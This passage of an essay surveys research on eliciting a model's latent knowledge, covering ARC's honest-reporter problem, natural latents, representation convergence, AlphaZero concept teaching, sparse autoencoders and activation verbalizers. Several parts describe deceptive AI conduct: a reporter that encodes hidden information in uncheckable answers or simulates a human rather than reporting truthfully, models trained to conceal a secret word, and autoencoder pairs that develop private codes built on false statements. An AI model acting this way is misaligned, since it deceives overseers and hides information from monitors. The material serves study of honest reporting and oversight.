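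The second predictor resembles an example by Christiano and colleagues, in which the model has a variable for each point in space and the translator checks the points in turn. *Ontological Crises* takes this idea to its extreme by representing a translation as a table of probabilities, with a row for every state of the world in the old model and a column for every state in the new one. Any such translation is linear if the model keeps one number for each possible state, so every concept is linear in some encoding. But 300 yes-or-no facts have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. What matters is whether a concept is linear in the much more compact encoding that training produces.

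A finer description of the world can also stop a concept from being linearly available. Suppose the predictor tracks atoms, with a feature for each tiny location that is 1 if a carbon atom is there. A diamond and a lump of graphite can contain the same number of carbon atoms. If either can lie anywhere in the vault at any angle, each location is as likely to hold an atom in one case as in the other (leaving aside effects near the walls), so the average linear score is the same for both. If some direction scored every diamond above a threshold and every lump of graphite below it, the averages would differ, so no direction can separate the two, even though the activations record the exact arrangement of the atoms. Telling them apart requires checking which atoms occur together, which takes products of features, as in the earlier example of a program that takes a lock without releasing it.

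### Asking only about consequences

Christiano and colleagues wanted only what they called narrow elicitation from the reporter, meaning truthful answers to questions that people already understand and that have a clear answer. The reporter has to reveal that the diamond is gone, but it does not have to explain the transistors. The researchers would accept a description of the cause as chance or as something beyond human understanding.

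One of their examples concerns people who think flu comes from miasma, or bad air, and who question a model that has learned about viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party, the model should answer that miasma was present, because something real produces the pattern these people call miasma. If a poisoner attacked the guests one by one, it should answer that miasma was absent. They thought such answers might be enough to keep people safe, and that people could leave the harder questions to their wiser future selves.

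Even if a model has concepts its supervisor lacks, the supervisor may need to know only their consequences in human terms, without needing a direction for the concepts themselves. In 2015, before Spectre was discovered, a code reviewer could not have asked whether a program was exposed to it, but could have asked whether an attacker could read the passwords. A chemist in 1890 could have asked whether further purification would bring the lead from uranium ore to its usual atomic weight, and a truthful "no" would have been valuable even to someone who had no concept of isotopes.

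Asking about a consequence we understand, such as whether an attacker can read the passwords, seems to replace the missing concept with a milder problem, either a hidden fact or an impractical test. For many safety questions that is real progress. But the model must still have a direction for that consequence, and the direction must give the right reading when the cause appears in none of the labelled examples. That requires the model to combine familiar and unfamiliar causes in one variable.

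The vault example gives some reason to expect this. No matter how the diamond disappeared, an inspector who opens the case will find it empty, the insurer will get a claim, and the owner will be upset. A predictor that has to forecast all of these events can save computation by working out once whether the diamond is gone. This reason is weaker for a model that reviews code, which might rate a program as risky from its general appearance without working out who could read what. The small code models that could tell a flawed program from its repaired version, but had no direction for "unsafe", may have done something like this.

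Narrow answers also leave some things out. A scientist who wants the theory gets only its predictions, and Christiano and colleagues accepted that some interference would go unreported. Suppose tiny machines in Bob's brain nudge his choice when a friend asks him for a random number. The reporter may attribute the number to chance, since people have no better explanation. But if the machines produce his answer when the friend asks for the capital of France, saying he learned it at school would be false. A narrow reporter could miss slow manipulation made up of many nudges of the first kind, which Christiano and colleagues treated as a separate problem.

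### Reasons to expect shared concepts

The opposing view is that the world leads different minds to the same concepts. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, calls this the natural abstraction hypothesis. One piece of evidence is that babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, which would be impossible unless they already had a short list of likely meanings. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a theorem about when such agreement is guaranteed.

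A latent is a variable that an agent does not observe directly but uses to explain its observations. Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, assign the same probabilities to a pair of observations X₁ and X₂. Each has a latent whose value, once known, makes X₁ and X₂ independent. Alice's latent is natural if she could also work out its value from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is an example, because it can be worked out from any one region of the gas, and distant regions are nearly independent once it is known.

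If Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of Bob's latent, whatever Bob's is. Fixing the value of Bob's latent makes X₁ and X₂ independent. Alice's latent can be computed from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, and the two results are always equal. Two independent quantities that are always equal must be constant, so Alice's latent has a single value for each value of Bob's.

No weaker condition gives the same guarantee. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, because X₁ and X₂ are independent given X₁. Alice's latent is then a function of his only if it can be computed from X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so Alice's latent must be computable from X₂ too.

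The theorem also allows for small errors. Wentworth and Lorell use the example of a coin of unknown bias flipped in two batches of 1,000. They record which side comes up more often in each batch. The two results nearly always match, and the theorem implies that someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first result, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin flip.

If Alice is the supervisor and Bob is the strong model, the theorem proves that a direct translator exists, but it does not limit how complicated the translator is. In the corridor, for example, "inside the vault" is a function of x, but it cannot be read from any direction. The theorem also assumes that the two agents make the same predictions, whereas a strong model is most useful where it predicts better than people do. After the transistor attack, for example, the model predicts that an inspector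 will find an empty case, and the supervisor does not. Natural latents also do not always exist. If the footage can be faked, it does not reveal whether the diamond is present, so the diamond's presence is not a natural latent over the footage and the inspector's findings.

The same theorem, with the roles reversed, also limits how strange a model's concepts can be. Suppose the model has a latent that is natural over two observations. If a person predicts the observations equally well and has a latent that accounts for the connection between them, the person's latent already determines the model's. So the model's natural latent can go beyond the person's only where the person predicts worse or leaves a connection unexplained. The chemist who blamed an impurity would have wrongly predicted that purifying the lead would restore its usual weight. This suggests that missing concepts, at least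 natural ones, should show up as bad predictions. Wentworth and Lorell did not test any of this on trained networks.

In 2024, Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as networks improve, their activations converge on a shared representation of reality, whatever data they learned from. They gave 1,024 images to a vision model and the matching captions to language models, then measured how much each image's ten nearest neighbours overlapped with its caption's. The overlap was greater for better language models.

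Later tests weakened this result. Some measures of similarity give higher scores to larger networks even when the networks have nothing in common. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) corrected for this and found that the trend towards overall similarity largely disappeared, while the agreement about neighbours survived. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) then argued that the surviving agreement is coarse. In a set of 1,024 items, the nearest neighbours of a picture of a car may be only loosely related to it. With millions of items, a vision model finds cars in the same pose and a language model finds captions about the same make of car. When the set was enlarged to 15 million items, the overlap between the two kinds of model's nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language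 models kept overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 when the set grew in the same way.

The similarity between the two kinds of model seems to lie in a few dominant directions. Koepke and colleagues used a standard set of photographs with long captions to compare how the models ranked pairs of items by similarity. The correlation was 0.75 using only the three strongest directions of variation and 0.55 using all of them. The trend with capability also levelled off for recent language models, at least when capability was measured by tests of knowledge and reasoning.

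Six language models did agree closely with one another, ranking similarities between captions within a category almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. This is encouraging for concepts that text expresses well, because language models learn from text that people wrote. But models can agree with each other on concepts that differ from ours, and *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that there is still no consensus about what they are converging on. Agreement about which inputs are similar is also weak evidence that models share any particular direction. For example, encoding the diamond's position as x or as (x, x²) places much the same positions next to each other, but only the second encoding has a direction for "inside the vault".

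### The prize and the Center's current work

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for ways to train an honest reporter. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, totalling $274,000, according to its *ELK prize results*. A proposal won a prize if it overcame every counterexample published by then. The Center then described a new counterexample to each main family of proposals.

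One family of proposals rewarded the reporter when its answers helped another AI, for example to guess the predictor's activations, on the theory that true answers carry the most usable information. The Center replied that the reporter could pass information in code through its answers to questions that people can't check. Another family trained a series of reporters for gradually larger predictors, so that each reporter would need only a small change from an honest one. But a larger predictor may add an entirely new way of predicting next to the old one. An honest reporter would need a new part to translate it, and simulating a person might be a smaller addition.

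The most important counterexample for linear probes is an objection to proposals that would let the reporter see only a small, fixed set of activations. The Center imagined a predictor that lists claims about the world in an internal language, with each claim's position depending on the order in which the predictor detected things. A linear probe applies the same weights to the same activations every time, so it would often read the wrong part of the list. Applying the same probe at every position and summing the results would solve the problem if the predictor writes each claim the same way wherever it appears, but not if a claim's form depends on the claims around it.

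The contest showed that each of the main proposals fails for some predictor the Center could imagine. Nobody tested whether trained networks resemble these imagined predictors, so the results give no reason to think that a linear probe would fail on any particular model.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) still refers readers to the 2021 report for an explanation of its agenda, but it now works on a more basic task: estimating what a network will do by analysing its weights instead of sampling its outputs. ARC hoped this analysis would lead to honest reporting through mechanistic anomaly detection, a way of noticing when an answer looks good for an unusual reason, such as a screen in front of the camera. An ARC researcher wrote in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) that nobody had turned this hope into a precise mathematical conjecture, and that it was "mostly on the back burner".

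In 2021 Christiano gave about a 50% chance that the problem of the honest reporter could be solved for every possible predictor. *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) announced Christiano's return as the Center's director and described a bet that explaining what a network does is not much harder than finding that behaviour by gradient descent. This is close to the opposite of the 2021 argument that science may be far less efficient than gradient descent, although people would not have to be able to follow the new explanations. Christiano gives a less than 50% chance that the bet succeeds, and about a 10% chance that the Center reaches its most ambitious goals before AI overtakes its researchers.

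## The case for finding unfamiliar concepts first and teaching them to people

Narrow elicitation leaves the supervisor's concepts as they are. Another response to the mismatch is to find out what the model has learned and teach it to an expert, so that the expert can judge cases that nobody could judge before. If this works, the supervisor can label examples of a concept that was previously unfamiliar. The most complete attempt comes from chess, where researchers at Google DeepMind extracted directions from AlphaZero without human labels and tried to teach the corresponding concepts to four grandmasters.

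### Human concepts in a self-taught network

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. Its neural network guides its search by suggesting moves and estimating who is winning. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) looked for human chess concepts in the network's activations. They labeled positions automatically using Stockfish, a conventional chess engine that calculates scores for concepts such as king safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move). They then fitted sparse linear probes, which use only some of the activations' entries.

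Many concepts were easier to predict from the network's inner layers than from the raw description of the board, so the network had partly computed them. Many also emerged at about the same early point in training, and a second training run developed them in much the same way. However, the concepts could usually be reconstructed only in part, and the evidence was only correlational. The 2022 journal version, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, concludes that human-understandable concepts should turn up in a wider range of systems than people had expected.

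This supports the optimistic view, since AlphaZero had no human data to copy the concepts from. But the probes needed Stockfish's scores, and engines only calculate scores for concepts people already have.

### Using the search in place of labels

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, used AlphaZero's own choices in place of labels. They defined a concept as a concise unit of knowledge that one agent can pass to another to help it solve a task. They also assumed that each concept is a direction. They called this a strong assumption, justified it by the success of linear probes elsewhere, and accepted that they might miss concepts of other forms.

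When AlphaZero considers a position, its search produces a preferred sequence of moves and other sequences that it explored and rejected. Schut and colleagues reasoned that the preferred sequence either increases some concept, such as the activity of the pieces, or avoids increasing one, such as the loss of a piece. They ignored rejected sequences that the search rated almost as highly, since the choice there may be arbitrary. For each step t, let z⁺(t) be the activations along the preferred sequence and z⁻(t) the activations along a rejected one. The concept vector v is the one with the smallest sum of absolute entries that satisfies

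v·z⁺(t) ≥ v·z⁻(t) at every step t,

with the inequality reversed for a concept that AlphaZero is avoiding. Minimizing the sum pushes most entries to zero. As written, a vector of zeros would satisfy the condition at no cost, so the working version presumably requires the preferred sequence to lead by some margin.

Here is a made-up case with three entries, two steps and a margin of 1:

| Step | Preferred | Rejected | Difference |
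|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 2, 1) | (2, 1, 2) | (2, 1, −1) |
| 2 | (3, 1, 3) | (1, 2, 2) | (2, −1, 1) |

Both (0.5, 1, 1) and (0.5, 0, 0) give the preferred sequence a lead of exactly 1 at each step. The method picks (0.5, 0, 0) because its entries add up to 0.5 instead of 2.5. The resulting concept depends only on the first entry.

One position supplies at most a few dozen inequalities, while layer 19, the layer the researchers mainly used, has 16,384 entries. Some vector will therefore almost always satisfy all the inequalities, whatever the reason for AlphaZero's preference, so finding one is not evidence that the concept is a direction. That evidence has to come from positions not used to fit the vector.

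The researchers first checked this on concepts people already have, using labelled examples. On held-out data, the inequalities held 99% of the time for the presence of a particular piece, 92% for a set of strategic themes, and 76% for Stockfish's concepts. A random vector would satisfy about half of them. So a single sparse direction sometimes works poorly even for familiar concepts. Pushing the activations along a strategic theme's vector made the network better at puzzles on that theme, which suggests that the network uses these directions.

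### The two filters

To find advanced concepts, Schut and colleagues collected 3,974 positions from AlphaZero's games in which the final network and a slightly weaker version disagreed about the best move. They extracted many candidate vectors from these positions but discarded nearly all of them.

The first filter, teachability, uses another network as the student. For each candidate, the researchers gathered prototypes, which are positions where the same vector also separates AlphaZero's preferred sequence from a rejected one. The student was the latest checkpoint from AlphaZero's training that chose the same best move as the final network on fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They report that this rule removed 97.6% of the candidates. Presumably they dropped a candidate when no checkpoint fell below that threshold. If so, the figure shows how few candidates AlphaZero acquired late in training,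 and is little evidence of how hard the others would be to teach.

The researchers then trained each student to imitate the final network on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. These students improved much more than students trained on random positions. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), reports that in 50 passes through the prototypes they reached a level that had taken AlphaZero 10,000 to 250,000 training iterations of self-play. These results are the best evidence that the vectors pick out something coherent. But training on prototypes also improved students' play on random positions more than training on random positions did, so some of the benefit must come from the prototypes being good training material in general.

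The second filter is for novelty. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from grandmasters' games and the same number from AlphaZero's games through AlphaZero's network, then computed the rank of each set of activations, which is the number of independent directions they span. At layer 19 the rank was 7,857 for the human games and 8,269 for AlphaZero's. The raw positions had ranks of 730 and 728, so AlphaZero's games were no more varied on the board. The researchers took the extra 412 directions as a hint that AlphaZero's games contain concepts that human games lack. This is weak evidence because rank counts a direction even if the activations barely vary along it, and a direction need not correspond to any concept.

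To score a candidate, they rebuilt its vector once from the k leading directions of the human games and once from the k leading directions of AlphaZero's games. The novelty score is the squared error of the human version minus that of the AlphaZero version. For example, if the candidate is (0.6, 0.8), the leading human direction is (1, 0) and AlphaZero's is (0, 1), the errors for k = 1 are 0.64 and 0.36, and the score is 0.28. A candidate passed only if its score was positive for every k they tried. This test removed a further 27.1% of the candidates, leaving fewer than 2%.

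Both sets of directions come from AlphaZero's own activations, one on positions from human games and the other on positions from its own games. The score therefore measures whether a direction is typical of positions from human games, not whether people have the concept. A familiar idea could score as new because grandmasters rarely get to use it, and an unknown idea could be missed because AlphaZero also detects it in ordinary human positions.

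### Four grandmasters

The participants were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, who have all held world championship titles. Kramnik also co-authored the 2021 study, so at least one participant had already spent time on AlphaZero's style of play.

Each player worked at home on three or four concepts, with different concepts for different players. They first spent two hours on puzzles made from the prototypes, typically four per concept. They then spent an hour studying AlphaZero's preferred continuations for the same puzzles, and two hours on new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers never named or described a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, unless the player's notes contained faulty reasoning. Schut and colleagues gave the raw scores in the journal version, without identifying the players:

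| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. The paper gives a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small, because whole-number changes with that pattern and average must have a standard error of at least about 0.3. The gain is therefore less than three standard errors, on a sample of four people.

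A bigger weakness is the lack of a control group. Schut and colleagues compared their AI students with students trained on random positions, but no grandmaster studied random AlphaZero games or took the second test without the lesson. The players may simply have learned to look for quiet, odd-looking moves. The researchers raise this possibility, but think top players are less prone to it because they already look for such moves. They describe the study as a proof of concept.

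The content of the lessons matters too. In one puzzle the grandmaster put a bishop on e3, its natural square. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn move to h6, then retreated to e3. The pawn on h6 weakens the Black king's position, so in one continuation White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still stand better, whereas the same sacrifice loses without that pawn move. The grandmaster called the idea "clever" and went from 0 of 4 to 2 of 4 on that concept.

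Strong players already know every idea in this puzzle, including provoking a pawn weakness and sacrificing a queen. The grandmaster was just not in the habit of combining them in such a position. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that it is not obvious what this puzzle has in common with others from the same concept. They suggest that AlphaZero gives less weight than people do to the value of the pieces and switches more readily between the two sides of the board. This is a gain in knowledge, but it is much closer to learning a hidden fact than to gaining a missing concept, such as isotopes in 1890.

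### Fragment length and Alzheimer's disease

Thomas McGrath, who worked on both chess studies, has since moved to Goodfire, a company that sells analysis of what AI models have learned. In January 2026, Goodfire published *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, a similar study in medicine done with Prima Mente, the company that built the model being studied.

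The model, Pleiades, has 7 billion parameters and was trained on human DNA sequences and methylation, the chemical tags that help control which genes are active. Dying cells shed fragments of DNA into the blood. Prima Mente trained a classifier on Pleiades's representations of these fragments to tell people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people, using blood from 81 people, about half of whom had been diagnosed with the disease.

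To find out what the classifier relied on, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rebuilds each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. It needs no labels but, like the chess method, assumes that the model's concepts are directions. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine tracked the length of the DNA fragments. The researchers had expected methylation to matter most, because earlier work had linked it to the disease.

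They then built a simple classifier that used only fragment lengths and tested it on 25 people from another group of patients. It had an AUROC of 0.78, against 0.55 for a classifier based on methylation alone. The 95% intervals, 0.56 to 0.95 and 0.29 to 0.79, overlap a great deal. Goodfire notes that length might reflect a difference in how the samples were collected, and that larger tests are under way. Both companies have a commercial interest in the result. According to GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, Prima Mente is already using Pleiades in a clinical study at 15 sites in the UK.

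Fragment length was already a human concept, and cancer researchers had been using it to detect tumours since at least 2019. The new finding was its relevance to Alzheimer's disease. The Alzheimer's researchers could recognize the features only because they already had a measurement to compare them with, and could test the idea only because the patients had diagnoses. Goodfire modestly describes the contribution as a way of deciding which hypotheses to test first.

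### Features in protein and genome models

Biology has many models trained on raw sequences, so it looks like a good place to find concepts that people don't yet have. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) makes the general case for using sparse autoencoders this way. But researchers have mostly scored the autoencoders' features by how well they match what biologists already know.

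*InterPLM* (2024) compared the features of protein language models, which learn from the amino-acid sequences of proteins, with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database of expert annotations. Up to 2,548 features in a single layer matched a known concept, compared with at most 46 neurons. Together the features covered 143 of the concepts, and the neurons covered 15. No features matched in versions of the model with random weights, so the matches reflect what the model learned. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) extended the comparison to a model with 3 billion parameters, whose features matched 233 of 476 concepts. Features of a model with 8 million parameters matched 72 or 95, depending on the kind of autoencoder. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models* (2025) similarly compared the features of a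 human genome model with known sites where proteins bind to DNA and switch genes on or off.

If the optimistic view is right, stronger models should hold more human concepts as directions, and these results fit that. They are less informative about unfamiliar concepts, because a feature's match score against the database is low whether the feature is a discovery, a mixture of several known concepts, or noise.

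Using an AI model to label the features does not remove the difficulty. According to *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026), GPT-5 wrote a biological description for each of the 16,384 features of the protein model ESMC. All but 271 fall into eleven familiar categories, such as binding sites and structural motifs. ESMC may have almost no unfamiliar concepts, but a labeller that learned biology from published papers would probably produce similar labels even if ESMC had many, because it has to describe each feature in existing terms.

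### Putting activations into words

The grandmasters had to work out each concept from examples. Explanations in words might be easier to learn from, and since late 2025 several groups have trained language models to write them.

An activation oracle is a language model that receives another model's activations along with a question, and answers in words. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained theirs on about a million examples. The tasks were to answer questions about a model's hidden instructions, answer yes-or-no questions about a text, and predict the words just before or after a passage. They tested the oracle on models trained to hint at a secret word but never say it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals.

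The secret word is only a hidden fact, yet Karvonen and colleagues found that their oracles often guess wrongly and answer even when they have little evidence. An oracle can also do well by reconstructing nearby text from the activations and answering from that, a problem that *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls text inversion. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that on some tasks, descriptions of activations added nothing to what a model could learn from the input text.

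*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduces a method that doesn't require researchers to ask questions about a model's activations, which helps when they don't know what to ask. One language model writes a description of an activation vector, and a second tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. The pair is trained to make the rebuilt vector accurate, and the trained pairs recovered 60–80% of the variance. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies.

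The English descriptions are weakest for unfamiliar concepts. Models can rebuild accurately from unreadable text, and in early experiments some pairs of models began producing garbled text while their accuracy kept improving. The researchers prevented this by first training both models on ordinary summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, and by adding a penalty to keep the text readable. The descriptions are readable because they started out as summaries in familiar terms, so a concept that has no name must either be paraphrased in existing words or end up in the 20–40% that the descriptions miss.

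A description can also be good enough to rebuild the activations without being true. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an independent version of the method by Chalnev, whose descriptions picked out the right activation vector from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Yet linear probes classified the same activations better than the system did. More worryingly, *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that, in an artificial setting where the truth was known, pairs of models trained together developed private codes in which the rebuilding depended on false statements.

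People can catch a false statement about a familiar subject. For example, the method's developers noticed when a description named a king who did not appear in the text. A supervisor can't check a description of a concept they lack in this way. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests whether descriptions reveal what a model cannot or will not state, such as the native language of someone who wrote an essay in English. These tests need known answers, so they only measure how well descriptions reveal facts the testers already know.

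*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) argues that people will need new words for machines' concepts. People must still be able to learn what those words mean, so the problem of teaching remains.

### Checking that someone has learned the concept

One way to test whether a person understands a machine's concept is to have them predict its value on new inputs. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes this and gives the example of a model that quizzes a player on "superhuman chess concept 23". The test is easy to run when the concept is a direction, because the dot product gives the right answer for any input. When nobody can read the concept's value, researchers can instead check whether people get better at a task, as the grandmaster study did.

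People may also learn more from definitions than from examples. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes a 2018 experiment by Muggleton and colleagues, in which people could not reliably infer a relational concept from examples but could apply a definition that a program had learned. The grandmasters saw only examples, so their scores may understate what they could have learned. But the program in the 2018 experiment produced its definition in symbols that people can read, and a direction in a neural network does not come with a readable definition.

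People won't necessarily learn what a strong model knows. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) contrasts AlphaZero with AlphaFold, whose predictions of protein shapes have not yet given biologists new intuitions. Teaching is also slow. Each grandmaster spent about five hours on three or four concepts, and these players, already among the best in the world, still missed more than half of the final puzzles. This is close to Christiano and colleagues' objection to having AI assistants speed up science.

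Chess also has the advantage that AlphaZero was trained to win, so its preferences are a good guide to which moves are strong. If the code reviewers copied the method, they would contrast programs that a model prefers with programs that it rejects. The direction they found would reflect whatever drives the preference, and for a model trained on human approval, that might be how safe a program looks to a reviewer. The reviewers could learn this concept perfectly and still approve unsafe code. To check whether the concept tracks actual safety, they would need outcome labels, such as a record of which programs attackers later broke into.

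## Does a direction form only for concepts people write about?

The strong model must already have formed a concept, whether people label it for the model or learn it from the model. Burns and colleagues warned that their experiments were a weak test of this, because their tasks included simple science questions and GPT-4's pretraining data very probably contained similar questions in some form. They called this problem pretraining leakage. A future model may never read a superhuman judgment about code, so it would have to acquire the ability by predicting unlabelled data or by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards). Burns and colleagues suspected that abilities acquired in these ways are harder to elicit, in which case their results are too optimistic.

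The leakage may have affected some of their methods more than others. Burns and colleagues also tried putting a few examples with the supervisor's labels into the prompt, without changing the model. This worked poorly for small students, but for the largest ones it matched or beat ordinary training on the supervisor's labels. A prompted model continues a text, so they guessed, without testing it, that prompting works best on tasks the model has seen in text, and that leakage inflates the results of prompting more than those of training.

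Their experiment with the DINO image models did not have this leakage, and the students still recovered 58% of the performance gap with the smaller network and 42% with the larger one. But dogs and cars look different, so the categories strongly influenced the pictures even though nobody had labelled them. The experiment does not show what happens to a concept that has little or no influence on the training data.

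### What next-word prediction builds into the activations

For language models, a theorem by Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, offers a partial answer. They suppose that hidden concepts, such as the topic or the writer's mood, generate both the text so far (x) and the next token (y), a token being a word or a piece of one. A model sees only x and y. If it learns to predict y perfectly, then under some conditions its final-layer activations are approximately

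h(x) ≈ A·[log p(cᵢ | x)] + b.

Here c₁, c₂ and so on are all the possible combinations of concept values, and the square brackets stand for a list with one entry per combination. A is a fixed matrix and b a fixed vector. So the activations encode the logarithm of each combination's probability given the text, and they mix these logarithms only by weighted sums. For a yes-or-no concept, there is then often a direction that recovers the log-odds of "yes", which is all a linear probe needs.

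The derivation compares two expressions for the same probability. A language model scores each token by h(x)·u(y), where u(y) is a fixed vector for that token, then exponentiates the scores and divides by their sum Z(x). Hence log p(y|x) = h(x)·u(y) − log Z(x). Bayes' rule gives the other expression, which holds for any combination c:

log p(y|x) = log p(c|x) + log p(y|c) − log p(c|x, y).

Since c does not appear on the left, the equation still holds after averaging over c, and Liu and colleagues average with the weights p(c|y). They then take the equation for some token yⱼ and subtract the one for a reference token y₀. The term log Z(x) cancels, which leaves

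(u(yⱼ) − u(y₀))·h(x) = Σᵢ [p(cᵢ|yⱼ) − p(cᵢ|y₀)] log p(cᵢ|x) + constant − leftover.

The constant comes from log p(y|c), which does not involve the text so far, and the leftover comes from log p(c|x, y). Each additional token gives another equation. With as many equations as h(x) has entries, one can solve for h(x), and the theorem follows if the leftover is negligible.

Several conditions have to hold. The token vectors must differ enough for the equations to have a solution, which ordinary training almost guarantees. Given the concepts, the earlier text must provide no further information about the next token, so grammar and repeated phrases must also count as concepts. For the leftover term to vanish, the text and the next token together must nearly determine the concepts, and changing the next token must barely change the concepts' probabilities.

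The last requirement weakens the result because it makes the sum's weights, p(cᵢ|yⱼ) − p(cᵢ|y₀), small. The proof's upper bound on the leftover is then about as large as the most the sum could contribute, so the proof does not show that the sum dominates the leftover.

A made-up case with one concept and two words shows where the formula works. Suppose half of all programs contain a certain fault, and users who comment on a program write either "crashes" or "works". They write "crashes" for 90% of the faulty programs and 10% of the sound ones. Let p be the probability, given the code, that a program has the fault. The true log-odds of "crashes" against "works" are ln[(0.1 + 0.8p)/(0.9 − 0.8p)], while the formula gives 0.8·ln[p/(1 − p)].

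| p | True log-odds of "crashes" | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| 0.9 | 1.52 | 1.76 |
| 0.99 | 2.11 | 3.68 |

The formula is accurate when the code leaves it unclear whether the program is faulty. It becomes inaccurate when the code makes the answer nearly certain, because the true log-odds can never exceed ln 9, or about 2.2. But the true log-odds always increase with p, so a linear probe with a threshold of 0 along the direction u("crashes") − u("works") still separates the probably faulty programs from the probably sound ones.

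Liu and colleagues tested a consequence of the theorem on 27 concepts with ready-made word pairs, such as male and female (actor, actress) or country and capital (Austria, Vienna). For each concept, the difference between the activations for the paired words should line up with the weights of a linear probe for that concept, but not with those of the other probes. They found this pattern in the Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek-R1 families, even when they computed the differences and fitted the probes on separate halves of the pairs. The match disappeared when they shuffled the labels.

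Their check of the theorem's conditions is less convincing. The theorem requires all combinations of concepts except the most likely one to have a total probability close to 0, but they estimated that total at about 0.75 even in the clearest 5% of cases. Their estimate forces the probabilities of 27 concepts to sum to 1, although several of the concepts can apply at once. A high figure was therefore almost inevitable, and it is weak evidence for or against the condition.

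### Concepts that leave traces without a name

The first step of the derivation gives a stricter result that needs none of the delicate conditions:

(u(yⱼ) − u(y₀))·h(x) = log p(yⱼ|x) − log p(y₀|x).

The model's next-token probabilities therefore determine its final activations, so if those probabilities are the same after two programs, the final activations are too, however much the programs differ. In the example, suppose users wrote "crashes" about half the faulty programs and half the sound ones. The log-odds would be 0 for every p, and no probe of any kind could find the fault at the final layer. If a concept never influenced any text, no probe could find it at the final layer in any context.

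Earlier layers can form directions for a wider range of concepts than the last layer. Liu and colleagues stress that their theorem covers only the last layer, and that directions often appear in middle layers and sometimes fade before the end. A fault in a program may not affect the next word of code but may affect a bug report a thousand words later. Since a language model can use its earlier activations when it predicts the bug report, training rewards it for working out the fault while it reads the code. Training offers no such reward if the fault never affects any later text. The model may still represent the parts of the concept. The simplest form of Spectre, for example, exploits a check on an index followed by a memory read that depends on that index, and a model that predicts code has to track both. But training would not reward it for representing the combination as dangerous.

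In the example, a direction can form for the fault without anyone naming it. The users know only that some programs crash, and the model tracks the fault because doing so helps it predict their complaints. However, the direction responds to anything that makes programs crash. The model can separate this fault from other causes only if they lead to different text, for example if this fault makes users write "at random" and another makes them write "at startup". An unrecognized concept with no distinctive symptoms has no direction separate from that of its symptoms. That may be good enough for a supervisor who asks only about consequences, as in the narrow elicitation that Christiano and colleagues proposed.

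Programs open to Spectre ran normally and nobody complained, so text written before the attack was discovered gave a model little to learn from. The lead from uranium ores is a more hopeful case. If chemists in 1890 had published tables of atomic weights for lead from different mines, a model trained to predict the tables would have done better by tracking the kind of ore, about 25 years before anyone could explain why the ore mattered. Liu and colleagues argue informally that language models learn people's compressed picture of the world, which leaves out whatever our senses and instruments can't detect. The tables would be a kind of exception, since text can record measurements that its writers misunderstand.

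Experiments on word embeddings, a much simpler kind of model, support the idea that models can learn from indirect traces. Word embeddings give each word a single vector based on which words appear near it. The names of the months form a circle in these models, as they do in large language models. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) deleted every sentence that mentioned two months, and the circle survived when the vectors had a moderate number of dimensions. They explain this by the time of year, which influences many words besides the months. January is next to February because both appear near the same winter words, even if no sentence mentions the two together.

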